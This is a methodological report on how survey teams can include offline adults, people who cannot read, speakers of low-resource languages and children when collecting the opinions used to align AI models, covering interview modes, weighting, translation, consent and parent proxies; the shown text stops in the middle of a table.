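Offline adults, adults who cannot read and speakers of languages with little data can state their own opinions, so no one needs to answer for them. Including them takes money and suitable survey methods. Survey teams have found ways to work without an internet connection, reading or a shared language, though some of these methods leave people out in new ways.

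### Sending an interviewer

In Burkina Faso, where about 30% of women can read, a national family planning survey chose 83 areas, picked 35 households at random in each and sent interviewers to question the women aged 15 to 49 who lived there. *Automated and Interviewer-Administered Mobile Phone Surveys in Burkina Faso* (Greenleaf, Gadiaga and colleagues, 2020) reports a response rate of 95.4% for this survey. Because the survey samples households, it can include people with no phone, and the interviewer can read everything aloud. This method is expensive because somebody has to travel to every household.

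People may also hold back in front of an interviewer. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compares six ways of putting the same ten questions to 315 married women in rural northern India, 82% of whom had at most primary schooling. When a local volunteer read a paper questionnaire aloud and wrote down the replies, the women answered only 46% of the questions on average. The questions began with age and education and ended with periods, contraception and who decides about the next child. Questions about chatbots would probably embarrass fewer people.

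*Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* compares what 398 people in a study of Kenyan sex workers told an interviewer with what they told a computer that played recorded questions. Among the men, 8.9% reported rape to the computer and 3.9% to the interviewer, and the difference seems to reflect embarrassment. Among the women, 49.3% told the computer that they had paid for sex, and 5.8% told the interviewer. This gap is so large that many of the women may have thought the computer was asking whether clients had paid them. An interviewer can notice such a misunderstanding and repeat the question.

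### Recorded questions

With recorded questions, the respondent listens through headphones and chooses an answer on a screen or keypad. The respondent doesn't have to read the question but still has to find the right answer on the screen, and *A Web-Based Audio Computer-Assisted Self-interview Application With Illustrated Pictures* notes that colours and symbols do not fully remove the need for some literacy. The application's designers added pictures for a survey of people from Myanmar living in Perth, Australia. *The 10-Step Cross-cultural Equivalence Process for Developing Measures for Culturally Informed Research* mentions that researchers recommend replacing "agree" and "strongly agree" with rows of smiley faces for Somali respondents.

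Evidence on who can handle recorded questions is mixed. In *Audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) may avert socially desirable responses about infant feeding*, mothers with primary schooling managed as well as those with secondary schooling, but there were only 80 mothers and all had been to school. *Implementation of Audio-Computer Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) among adolescent girls in humanitarian settings* covers nearly 1,800 girls in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, whose understanding of the survey varied with their education but not their age.

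Some people who do not understand a recording answer anyway. *Interviewing adolescent girls about sexual and reproductive health*, a study from Zambia, cites research in Zimbabwe in which adolescents admitted doing this because they were embarrassed to ask for help. Adults without schooling may well do the same. One safeguard is a practice question with a known answer. For example, the first question in the recorded version of the Burkina Faso survey was which country the woman lived in.

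### Phone calls

Greenleaf and colleagues took 1,766 women from the household survey who owned a phone and had agreed to further contact, and randomly assigned half to a phone call with a live interviewer and half to a call with recorded questions that they answered on the keypad. A person still opened the recorded calls and explained what to do. The response rate was 50.3% with the live interviewer and 19.8% with the recording. About a quarter of the women in each group never picked up, so the difference arose after women answered the phone. Of all the women assigned to the recording, 23.2% agreed to take part but dropped out before answering half of the questions, compared with 1.9% of those assigned to an interviewer.

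Less educated women were also less likely to finish the recording, with 12.4% of those who had never been to school completing it, against 28.5% of those with secondary schooling. A pollster who relied on it would therefore hear least from the people the method is meant to include.

These figures leave out women without a phone. The original survey interviewed 3,215 women at home. If about 55% of them had a phone and agreed to a call, and half of those completed a live call, live calls reached roughly 28% of the original sample. Recorded calls reached about 11%.

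Automated calls are still attractive because they are cheap. *Survey research with a random digit dial national mobile phone sample* reports that a Ghanaian survey completed about 13,000 interviews in 27 days at an estimated $4.95 each. Automated systems make up for refusals by dialling more numbers. *Effect of the Data Collection Method on Mobile Phone Survey Participation* analyses an experiment in which live interviewers in Bangladesh contacted about 7 numbers for each completed interview and the automated system about 59. In Tanzania, the figures were about 10 and 65.

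Dialling more numbers does not change who answers. *Interactive voice response surveys as a method for increasing the representativeness* (Tlhajoane, Muthema and colleagues, 2025) describes automated calls to 24,924 numbers in Malawi, with recordings in the country's four main languages. The calls asked only which language people preferred and where they lived. About 24% of the numbers produced a completed call, and about a third of the people who engaged lived in the countryside, where 84% of Malawians live. The team then passed the rural numbers to live interviewers for a longer survey. Each rural number cost $8.75 to find, but the interviewers then needed 6.3 calls per completed interview instead of 11.9. A developer could look for offline adults the same way. Some groups would still be scarce. *A nationwide mobile phone survey for tobacco use in Tanzania*, for example, reports unfilled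 quotas for women aged 45 and over.

Maurya's other methods were spoken or partly spoken, and they kept the women answering for longer.

| Method | Women | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer reads out a paper questionnaire | 60 | 46% |
| Form on a phone screen, with optional audio | 60 | 51% |
| Spoken questions on a web page | 45 | 68% |
| Automated phone call in a neutral voice | 60 | 74% |
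| Phone call with an AI interviewer that reassures the caller and adapts to her | 45 | 83% |
| The same, with a matching voice, local forms of address and sounds such as "hmm" | 45 | 89% |

The gap between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. The larger gaps are hard to interpret too, because Maurya did not assign the women to methods at random. Each of 21 volunteers used one method with 15 women, so a persuasive volunteer or an easier village could explain part of the difference. Maurya did not check whether the answers were true or carefully considered, and notes that women who kept going may just have been agreeing with the caller.

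Nobody told the women that the voice belonged to an AI system, and Maurya acknowledges that this weakens their consent. The problem would be worse in a survey about how AI should behave, because respondents would be judging AI systems without knowing they were talking to one. The method also depends on good speech technology in the respondent's language. Hindi has it, but for a low-resource language a team would have to record a human speaker, as the Malawi team did, and the survey could no longer be a conversation.

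### Hearing two answers instead of reading them

Much of the feedback that shapes chatbots consists of choices between two written answers. To collect the same data from someone who cannot read, an interviewer would have to read both answers aloud, or a phone would have to play them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether people judge spoken answers the same way as written ones. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, turned each pair of answers into speech and randomly assigned American online workers to read or listen. The 94 people kept in the sample each rated 20 pairs on a scale from 1 to 100.

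When ratings were averaged over about nine raters, readers and listeners favoured the same answer in 53 of the 100 pairs, hardly better than chance. Two groups of readers would also have disagreed on some pairs, especially close ones, but the effect of listening varied across pairs by more than chance would explain. Length mattered less to listeners than to readers, perhaps because a long answer is tiring to hear. Listeners also picked a winner on smaller differences in rating.

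If people prefer different answers when they listen than when they read, a developer who combines spoken judgements from people who cannot read with written judgements from everyone else cannot tell whether a difference between the groups comes from their opinions or from the format. Having some literate people listen to the answers too would separate the two effects.

Spoken comparisons are slow but affordable. Listeners took 136 seconds per pair and readers 79. With nine listeners for each of 500 pairs, the listening would take

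500 × 9 × 136 seconds = 170 hours

At the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid, about 170 hours of listening would cost $2,040. People who have never used a chatbot would need longer, and finding them would cost more than the listening. Nine listeners per pair of answers are enough to rank the two fairly reliably, but a distributional target needs the share of people who prefer each answer. With nine listeners, the standard error (typical sampling error) of that share is up to 17 percentage points. With 100, it is at most 5 points, but listening would take nearly 1,900 hours.

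Researchers can find that many listeners, even in many languages. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) reports more than 120,000 paired judgements by over 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages. They judged the quality of synthetic voices, which is simpler than judging advice. In the main American experiment, the listeners still read the earlier part of each conversation on a screen, so an interviewer would have to play that part aloud too.

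### "Don't know" and yes to everything

Even when people can take part in a survey, their schooling can affect what their answers mean. Survey methodologists generally expect people with less education to choose "don't know" more often and to agree more readily with whatever statement they hear, though the strength of these tendencies varies by question and country. The Zimbabwean adolescents who guessed and the less educated women in Burkina Faso who gave up on the recordings fit that expectation, but neither tendency was measured directly.

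Dropping "don't know" answers reduces the influence of groups that give them more often. Suppose half of a sample has no schooling, and 40% of that half say "don't know" to a question, compared with 10% of the rest. People without schooling then make up 0.3 / 0.75 = 40% of those who answer, instead of half. If 40% of them say yes and 60% of the others do, the reported share of yes answers is 52% instead of 50%. A pollster can correct this by weighting the people who answered by schooling, assuming that those who said "don't know" would have split the same way as the rest of their group.

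Agreeing too readily does more damage because it produces answers that look like opinions. Suppose two groups are each evenly divided on a statement, but 30% of people in the first group agree with anything, compared with 5% in the second. The first group would show 65% agreement (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) and the second 52.5%, a gap of 12.5 points between groups with the same split of opinion.

To estimate how many people agree with everything, a pollster can read half of each group the statement "a chatbot should refuse to give medical advice" and the other half its opposite. In the first group, 65% will agree with the statement and 65% with its opposite. The shares add up to 130%, and the extra 30 points are the people who agree with everything. Removing them gives (65 − 30) / 70 = 50%, the true figure. The method assumes that the two statements really are opposites and that nobody disagrees with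 everything. Paired comparisons avoid the problem because there is no statement to agree with. People in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment favoured the answer that came second, but playing the two answers in random order cancels this bias on average.

### Opinions from people who have never used AI

Someone who has never used a chatbot can hardly have a settled view on whether its answers should open with a summary. But she may have a very good view on whether a benefits office should let a program reject an application before any person has read it, particularly if the office has rejected hers. The Stanford survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that helps doctors write up their notes. Patients never use it, but a mistake in the notes can harm them. For questions about how an institution uses AI, knowing the institution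 may matter more than knowing the software. Polls on nuclear power likewise include people who have never worked at a plant.

People may make up an answer to be polite. One check is to ask them the same yes/no question again a few weeks later. If everyone guessed at random both times, about half would repeat their first answer. If 55% repeat it, a developer who trained a model on the answers would be training it mostly on noise. If 85% do, most of the answers were not random guesses, even if the respondents know little about AI.

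Interviewers could demonstrate a chatbot so that respondents can judge it from experience rather than guess. The interviewer brings a phone, and the respondent asks it something aloud and hears the reply. This also collects a question that the feedback datasets would otherwise miss. But whoever picks the demonstration can influence the result, since a fluent answer about crop disease would make AI look useful and a confident mistake would do the opposite. To measure the demonstration's effect, interviewers could show it to a random half of the sample before asking for opinions and to the other half afterwards, then compare the two halves' answers. Which answers belong in the target depends on what the developer wants to know. Answers given before the demonstration describe offline adults as they are now, while those given after it are a better guide to what they will want once they start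 using chatbots.

Organisers can go further by inviting a random sample of people to a deliberative meeting lasting a day or a weekend. They brief the participants, let them question specialists and discuss the matter in small groups, and survey them before and after. Participants don't need to read, because everything can happen aloud. But people who can leave their farm or their children for a weekend are not typical, confident speakers can dominate a small group, and interpreters add to the cost. If only the offline adults deliberate, the target will also combine the considered views of 24% of the population with the offhand views of the other 76%. A fair comparison would require online adults to deliberate too, which would raise the cost again. For writing a rule, such as when a benefits office must provide a human, a hundred people who have thought about it for a day may be more useful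 than a thousand who have not. However, a sample of a hundred gives a standard error of about 5 points when estimating how many people hold each view.

### The price of weighting up a few respondents

Because these interviews are expensive, survey teams are tempted to do a few and give them large weights. Take a sample of 1,000 people of whom 50 are offline, in a population where 24% should be, the world's offline share. Each offline respondent gets a weight of 0.24 / 0.05 = 4.8, and each online respondent gets 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8. The weighted figures now have the right mixture of people, but they are less precise, because a few answers count for a lot. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision:

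n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each person's weight. Here the weights add up to 1,000, and the sum of their squares is 50 × 4.8² + 950 × 0.8² = 1,152 + 608 = 1,760. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 1,760 ≈ 568. The survey paid for 1,000 interviews and got the precision of 568.

The figure for the offline group is much less precise, since it still comes from 50 people. If they are evenly divided, its standard error is √(0.25 / 50) ≈ 7 points, so the margin of error is about 14 points. If 54% of the 50 said yes, the true share among offline adults could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%.

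Adding more online respondents hardly helps, as these alternatives show.

| Online respondents | Offline respondents | Effective sample size | Standard error, everyone | Standard error, offline adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 568 | 2.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 10,000 | 50 | 827 | 1.7 points | 7.1 points |
| 950 | 100 | 845 | 1.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 760 | 240 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
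| 600 | 400 | 904 | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |

Fifty more offline interviews improve the national figure slightly more than 9,050 more online ones. With only 50 offline respondents, the effective sample size cannot exceed 868, however many people answer online. The last row shows the strategy the Tanzanian study recommends, which is to interview more people from a hard-to-reach group than its size warrants and then weight them down. This makes the national estimate a little less precise but gives a usable estimate for the group.

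The formula covers only sampling error. It assumes that the 50 people resemble all offline adults. If they are just the ones who answered the phone, they may differ from the rest, and a weight of 4.8 would amplify those differences too.

### From a translated survey to a model that can answer

To include speakers of a low-resource language, somebody first has to translate the questions. The World Values Survey's 15% threshold would require no translation in a country with ten languages of 10% each. If the survey uses one of those languages, and half of each other group also speaks it, the survey covers 10% + 45% = 55% of the country. Each additional translation would add up to 5 points, so full coverage takes ten versions. People in the other nine groups who speak the survey's language will probably have more schooling or live nearer a city, so the missing 45% will differ from the 55% in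 more than language.

Interviewers can translate questions as they ask them. In the phone survey in Burkina Faso, interviewers worked from a French questionnaire and translated it into five languages during the call, using wording agreed in training. This is cheaper than printing ten questionnaires, but nobody can check afterwards exactly what each respondent heard.

Even a careful translation of a survey question may not measure the same thing as the original. A language may have no everyday word for "privacy", or its usual word for "advice" may suggest an elder's instruction that one is expected to follow. In the second case, speakers asked whether a chatbot should give advice on family matters would be answering a different question from everyone else. "Somewhat agree" may sound like polite refusal in one language and warm approval in another. *The 10-Step Cross-cultural Equivalence Process*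 also includes the interview method among the things to match to the community, because a format that suits readers can distort the answers of people who cannot read.

A translation error affects comparisons between language groups much more than it affects the national figure. If the wording shifts yes answers by 10 points in a language that 10% of people speak, the national share moves by 1 point, but the results will show a false 10-point difference between that group and everyone else. One way to test a translation is to randomly assign people who speak both languages to one version or the other. With 400 people per version, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the test would reliably catch only large errors. Bilingual people may also understand a clumsy translation better than people who speak only that language.

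Feedback on model answers is scarcer than survey data. Indonesian has over 200 million speakers, but according to *IndoPref* (2025), no earlier dataset recorded which Indonesian answers native speakers preferred. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes how the number of African languages covered drops sharply at each stage of building an AI system.

Developers often use translation to make up for a lack of data in a language. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 English comparisons into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. Training on such data may well produce a model that writes better Swahili. But each translated comparison keeps the preference recorded for the English version, which serves as a proxy for Swahili speakers' own preferences. The target therefore represents them no better than if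 the developer had left them out.

Finally, the model has to reply in sound grammar, or raters can't judge what its answers say about inheritance or vaccination. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes tests in Basque in which people scored linguistic quality separately, because not every model writes sound Basque.

The language of the question also changes a model's opinions. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) found that asking in the language of a country's World Values Survey questionnaire brought models closer to that country's answers in over 82% of 240 comparisons. They could test this only where a translated questionnaire existed. When they asked in English, DeepSeek-R1, one of the models they tested, scored about 0.90 for agreement with the United States and about 0.79 with Egypt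 and Myanmar, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### Carrying preferences from one language to another

If collecting preferences in every language is too expensive, a developer could collect a few and generalise from them. Galatolo and Beloucif tested a way to do this in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (August 2026). A group marks which answer it prefers in each of up to 500 pairs. The researchers feed each answer to a language model and record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from these numbers which answer people preferred. The probe then labels about 50,000 more pairs, and they train a model on those labels.

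On an English dataset, a model trained on the probe's labels beat one trained directly on 500 real labels in four of five cases. Under the least forgiving training method, the result matched training on between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels. Another language model judged most of these comparisons, and four people did a small check.

The results by language are less encouraging than they look at first.

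| What the probe had to guess | Language | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers people preferred | German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Italian, Japanese | 65–69% |
| Whether a post is positive or negative | Most of the African languages tested | Over 70% |
| Whether a post is positive or negative | Mozambican Portuguese | Up to 84% |
| Whether a post is positive or negative | Amharic | 58–60% |

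All seven languages in the preference test have plenty of data. The African results are for a different task, detecting the mood of Twitter posts, so they do not show that the probe can learn what Swahili or Amharic speakers want from a chatbot. Guessing would give 50%, so the Amharic result is weak even on this easier task. Galatolo and Beloucif attribute it to Amharic's different writing system. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese, Russian and Japanese don't use the Latin alphabet either. A shortage of Amharic text is at least as likely a cause.

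Low accuracy matters more for a distributional target than for ranking answers. Suppose that 70% of a group prefers one kind of answer and the probe is right 59% of the time, whichever kind a person prefers. The share estimated from the probe's labels would be 0.7 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.41 ≈ 54%. At 67% accuracy it would be about 57%. The errors move the estimate towards an even split, so the majority looks much smaller than it is.

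Galatolo and Beloucif grouped PRISM's data by the raters' location and age. In a model that had only learned to predict text, the activations for preferred and rejected answers were distinct, but in the aligned version the distinction was much weaker or gone. This suggests that ordinary alignment training makes a model worse at recognising the preferences of people unlike its original raters, which matters for anyone who wants to use a chatbot as the judge. In six of eight tests, models trained on 500 labels from PRISM's African participants aged 18 to 24 gave answers closer to that group's preferred answers than models trained on all the group's labels did. Every PRISM participant wrote in English, so the study tested preferences across cultures but not across languages.

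Other research finds that ability transfers better than this. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that when models learn to reason in one language, much of the improvement carries over to others, although for Swahili and Telugu, data in the language itself helps more. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), a judge model trained on English examples to score answers against separate criteria also improved in other languages, and 20% to 30% of the English data was enough. That is plausible for criteria that mean much the same everywhere, such as accuracy. But on whether a chatbot should encourage a daughter to defy her father, English examples would teach the judge what English-speaking raters think.

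### When speakers collect the data themselves

Speakers of a language can also organise data collection themselves. The Basque test was open to anyone who spoke the language, however well. In 14 days, about 1,680 people compared models' answers and recorded 12,890 preferences. Few large languages have a comparable collection relative to their number of speakers. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* describes the Aya project, in which collaborators from over 100 countries wrote and checked instructions for training models in 65 languages.

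Such projects address the language barrier but usually not the others. Most of the Basque participants had a university degree, as did most participants in better-funded projects. Galatolo and Beloucif warn that if the few hundred labels come from the most accessible or vocal members of a community, the probe will spread that subgroup's preferences across the whole dataset. If 500 labels were expanded to 50,000, those preferences would shape 100 times as many labels.

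Local people can also help reach those with less schooling. In Maurya's study, each volunteer consulted three community health workers, women who already visited families in the area. The health workers suggested how to address respondents, chose the one of five synthetic voices closest to local speech, and judged whether sample questions sounded natural. The researchers still wrote the questions. If health workers or village associations also helped decide what to ask about AI, they might raise matters that a developer would not think of, such as who is responsible when the clinic's system refuses a patient who cannot read the screen.

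## Can children be asked, and when must someone answer for them?

Many of the children missing from opinion-based targets can answer survey questions. A child's ability to answer depends on her age and on the question's wording and subject. The usual age limit of 18 ignores these differences and excludes 17-year-olds as well as toddlers.

### What children can report, and from what age

De Leeuw's (2011) guide *Improving Data Quality when Surveying Children and Adolescents* puts the lowest age for a structured questionnaire at about seven. Below that age, a parent or carer has to answer for the child.

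| Age | Can they answer a questionnaire? | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 | No | Too little language and memory for the task |
| 7 to 11 | Yes, if the questions are simple and the researchers have tested them | Children take words literally, forget the options and want to please |
| 12 to 15 | Yes, in a form close to the adult one | Boredom, vague wording, pressure from friends |
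| 16 and 17 | Yes, much like adults | Friends or siblings in the room |

These ages come mainly from studies in Western Europe and the United States, and de Leeuw warns that children who lack schooling or food may develop later. *Children and Adolescents as Respondents* gives a more cautious figure, reporting that survey researchers generally assume children can answer from about ten. Lowering the age limit would still include many more people. About 0.9 billion of the world's 2.4 billion minors are under seven, so a worldwide survey that started at seven would cut the share of people excluded by age from nearly 30% to about 11%. Starting at 12 would cut it to about 20%.

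Questions for children need more careful wording than questions for adults. *Children as Respondents in Survey Research* (Borgers, de Leeuw and Hox, 2000) describes children who said they had not been on a school field trip because they had been on a class field trip. In the pilot of a British survey of 11-to-16-year-olds, interviewers read aloud a question that mentioned "people of my age", and some respondents tried to guess the interviewer's age. Children under about 11 also struggle with negatives, so pairing a statement with its opposite, to catch people who agree with everything, works with them only if the opposite contains no "not".

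De Leeuw recommends checking each text with a formula that estimates the age at which someone could read it:

Reading age = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 10.59

"Should a chatbot give people advice about private family matters?" has ten words and 18 syllables, which gives a reading age of about 14½. Half of readers that age would fail a comprehension test, so de Leeuw advises setting a question's reading age two years below the respondents' age, which makes this one suitable for 16- and 17-year-olds. "Should a chatbot talk to you about your family?" has nine words, 13 syllables and a reading age of about 10, so it suits 12-year-olds. But it is about the respondent's own family, while the first question is about what chatbots should do for people in general. A developer who simplifies a question for children may therefore have to give adults the simple version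 too for the two groups' answers to be comparable.

Borgers and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 443 Dutch children aged seven and eight to 25 yes/no questions about reading, which an instructor read aloud. Children who did poorly on reading tests skipped 0.34 questions on average, against 0.16 for the others. Encouragingly, even the weaker group answered nearly 99% of the questions. The answers of children with poor reading comprehension were also slightly less consistent with one another. De Leeuw thinks the children's command of language explains the differences, since none of them had to read the questions.

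Whether to ask a child or a parent depends on the subject. De Leeuw would ask children about their feelings and about whatever their parents don't see, such as what they eat at school. Until adolescence, she would ask a parent about vaccinations and visits to the doctor. By the same rule, researchers would ask a nine-year-old whether a chatbot's explanation confused her and ask her parents whether the family pays for the chatbot.

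### Ten-year-olds with political opinions

A child who answers consistently might simply be repeating what she hears at home rather than giving her own opinion. Johnston, Opertti and Keskintürk (2026), in *Values and Political Preferences in Childhood*, tested this with 228 children, nearly all aged 10 to 12, and 173 of their parents in North Carolina. The children answered during a video call with a researcher, who stayed muted and off camera but was available to help. They could press a button to hear a recording of each question. The team deliberately kept the adult wording of the political questions.

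To measure values, the researchers showed each child 15 pairs of phrases, such as "trying new and different things" and "being obedient, following the rules", and asked which mattered more. They then placed every child and every value as points on a map with two dimensions. One dimension runs from openness to change to conservation, which here means attachment to rules, tradition and security. The other runs from concern for others to self-enhancement, meaning power and achievement. The chance that a child chooses value A over value B is

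P(A over B) = F(x · a − x · b)

Here x is the child's position, a and b are the positions of the two values, the dot measures how far two positions point the same way, and F turns the result into a probability. A reward model uses the same kind of formula, so these children were doing a short version of chatbot raters' task, with phrases instead of whole answers.

Children who leaned towards conservation gave more conservative answers on issues such as abortion, immigration and guns, and they liked Donald Trump and the Republicans more. Among the 196 children whose parents also answered, going from one end of the children's range of values to the other went with a shift of 1.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) in their ratings of candidates and parties, and of 0.51 on issues. When the researchers accounted for the parent's values, the parent's own answers and the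 family's income, the shifts fell to 0.54 and 0.35, both still clearly above zero. The links with self-enhancement shrank to about 0.1 and could be due to chance.

Parents account for much of what these children think about politics, though not all of it. The researchers surveyed only one parent per family and did not measure the influence of schools, friends or the internet, so the rest may not come from the child's own reasoning. The sample is also unusual. About 95% of the parents had a university degree, and fewer than 2% of the 12,500 households that received a letter took part, although many of the households contacted had no child of the right age. Children from less political homes may have fewer opinions. For a distributional target, though, whether a child holds an opinion matters more than where it came from, just as adults' opinions count even if they came from their parents.

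The children chose "don't know" more than 20% of the time, compared with less than 3% for their parents. Seventy per cent of the children could not or did not say whether they were liberal or conservative. Johnston and colleagues found no sign that the children who answered differed politically from those who did not, after accounting for what the survey measured, though a sample of this size could miss a modest difference.

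### Where young and old differ

Most of the evidence on how far children's opinions differ from adults' comes from people slightly too old to be children. For the Changing Childhood Project, UNICEF and the polling company Gallup telephoned more than 21,000 people in 21 countries in 2021. One group was aged 15 to 24 and the other 40 or over (UNICEF USA, *Childhood in the 21st Century*, 2021).

According to the youth charity Youthscape, 57% of young people and 39% of older people thought the world was becoming a better place with each generation. Young people were also more supportive of the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people and more likely to trust science. The generations differed more in rich countries than in poor ones. UNICEF's *A Tumultuous World Through Children's Eyes* reports on a later round covering 55 countries, in which 27% of 15-to-24-year-olds identified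 more with the world than with their country or local area, about twice the share among people aged 65 and over.

The differences between young and older people that matter most for AI are in their views on technology. The World Economic Forum (2022), summarising the first round, reports that young people were far more likely than older people to think digital technology benefits children, and much less worried about online privacy. A target built only from adults' answers would probably make a model more cautious about children's online lives than children are.

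It is hard to say how much more wary. If people under 18 thought like the 15-to-24-year-olds, and all adults thought like the over-40s, leaving out children would shift the figure for "the world is getting better" by 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points. The real shift would be smaller, because many adults are under 40. The project also didn't interview anyone under 15, and an eight-year-old may differ from a 20-year-old as much as a 20-year-old differs from a pensioner.

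### The right to be heard

On average, 58% of the young people in the 2021 poll thought it very important that political leaders listen to children. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989 and ratified by every UN member state except the United States, already requires something similar. It defines a child as anyone under 18, unless national law sets adulthood earlier.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who is capable of forming views the right to express them freely in all matters affecting the child. Governments must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Article 5 says that parents should guide their children in a way that fits the children's "evolving capacities", so parents should guide less as the child becomes able to decide. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration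 in decisions about children. In 2009, the committee that monitors the Convention advised governments to presume that children can form views and discouraged them from setting a minimum age for hearing children.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires adults to listen to children and take their views seriously, but adults can still decide against those views. A distributional target counts every included answer as a full vote, so it cannot represent a view that must be considered but can be overruled.

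A developer could express "due weight" as a number, for example by counting an 11-year-old's answer half as much as an adult's. But survey weights are assigned per person, and one weight can't reflect a child's maturity on every subject. An 11-year-old may understand teasing in a school chat group better than adults do and know nothing about pensions. Somebody would have to set a separate weight for each question, and adults would be tempted to judge children immature wherever the children disagreed with them.

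The Convention binds governments, not companies. A ministry that chooses a tutoring program for its schools is making a decision that affects children, so it should hear their views. A company that recruits raters for a general chatbot has no such duty under the Convention itself, even if pupils later use the product.

### Age limits, permission and children already using AI

The usual research rules don't forbid asking children for their opinions. ESOMAR, an international association for opinion and market research, requires a parent's or guardian's permission for respondents under 14, unless national rules differ, as de Leeuw reports. The Society for Research in Child Development also expects researchers to get the child's own agreement, after an explanation the child can follow. In the United States, websites need a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under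 13. Under European Union data protection law, the default age is 16, and member countries can set it as low as 13. Organisers who limit a dataset to adults avoid having to get permission and write simpler questions, but the law rarely requires that limit.

Permission has its own effect on the results, because the parents who refuse are not a random group. Suppose researchers ask teenagers whether a chatbot should keep their questions secret from their parents. Half of the teenagers have strict parents, and 80% of these say yes. Of the other half, 50% say yes, so the true share is 65%. If 20% of strict parents allow their child to take part and 60% of the others do, the survey reports

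(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.23 / 0.4 = 57.5%

The survey understates the demand for secrecy because the people who want secrecy most are the least represented among its respondents. The numbers are invented, but the problem will arise wherever a question concerns something parents and children disagree about.

Permission for one purpose also doesn't cover another. In *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) discuss hospitals that record children's emergency treatment and might use the footage for staff training, quality checks or AI development. They propose that families approve or refuse each use separately, with the strictest option as the default, and note that nobody has studied how children feel about such recordings when they grow up. Feedback on chatbots is usually less intimate, but a mother who lets her son rate a chatbot's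 replies for a school project has not agreed that a company may train a commercial model on his ratings. He may object at 18, when his influence will be hard to remove from a model already trained on them.

Minors use these products in large numbers. *Open Problem* (Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen, 2026) cites a European survey of more than 25,000 children aged 9 to 16, 72% of whom had used generative AI in the previous month. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a survey in which around three in ten US teenagers used chatbots daily. Most platforms set 13 as the minimum age for unsupervised use, so many of the European children who had used generative AI were probably below that age.

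Children are missing from some of the data but not all of it. PRISM and Community Alignment exclude them by rule, but some of the clicks that companies collect from ordinary users must come from children. Hallitschke and colleagues note that OpenAI began predicting its users' ages only at the beginning of 2026. When it trained on users' clicks in April 2025, it probably had little way to tell a 12-year-old's click from an adult's, unless the child had given her real age. The click of a child who isn't identified counts as much as an adult's, without her parents' knowledge or any allowance for her age.

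### How well parents know their children's answers

Research has found only weak agreement between children and the parents who might answer for them. In 1987 the psychologist Thomas Achenbach and two colleagues combined 119 studies in which several people described the same child's emotional and behavioural problems. They measured agreement with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.60 between similar observers, such as two parents, but only 0.22 between children's own reports and those of parents, teachers and other observers. Agreement was somewhat higher on visible problems such as aggression than on hidden ones such as anxiety.

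Christine Eiser and Rachel Morse's 2001 review of studies of children's quality of life found that parents and children agreed more about physical health than about the child's feelings or friendships. Parents are therefore more useful for the facts that de Leeuw would ask them about anyway than for their children's opinions.

Achenbach and his colleagues found slightly higher agreement for children aged 6 to 11 than for adolescents, so a parent's answer becomes less accurate just as the child becomes able to answer for herself.

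Johnston and colleagues found a correlation between parents' and children's values of 0.23 for conservation and 0.13 for self-enhancement. Parents' values therefore account for about 5% and 2% of the differences between children (the square of each correlation). Fifteen choices measure a child's values only roughly, which lowers these figures. Correcting for this raises the correlations to around 0.5, or 25% of the differences, with a lot of uncertainty.

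Opposite mistakes can still cancel out in the group's shares, as they partly do for patients and their relatives. In the North Carolina data, this worked only for self-enhancement, where parents and children had similar averages. On conservation, the parents' average was 0.17 and the children's was −0.02, a gap larger than the standard deviation among the children (0.16). But these were the parents' own values, and parents who tried to predict their children's answers might do better.

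The gap may be even wider on AI itself. In a survey that Hallitschke and colleagues cite, only 6% of 2,290 American mothers saw AI as positive for children.

### Demeny voting as a weighting rule

In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents should cast votes for their underage children. He wanted politicians to do more for families, in the hope that people would have more children. Members of the German parliament proposed versions of the idea in 2003 and 2008 without success. In a survey it becomes a weight. If both parents take part, each counts as one person plus half a person for every child they have together:

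w = 1 + ½ × (number of children)

In a hypothetical community of 100 people, there are 15 couples with two children each and 40 other adults. Each of the 30 parents gets a weight of 2 and each other adult a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 100, the size of the community. The adults are asked whether a homework chatbot should give the full answer whenever a pupil wants it. Among the parents, 20% say yes, as do 40% of the other adults, and 70% of the children would say yes if anyone asked them.

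| Who counts | Calculation | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only | (30 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.4) / 70 | 31.4% |
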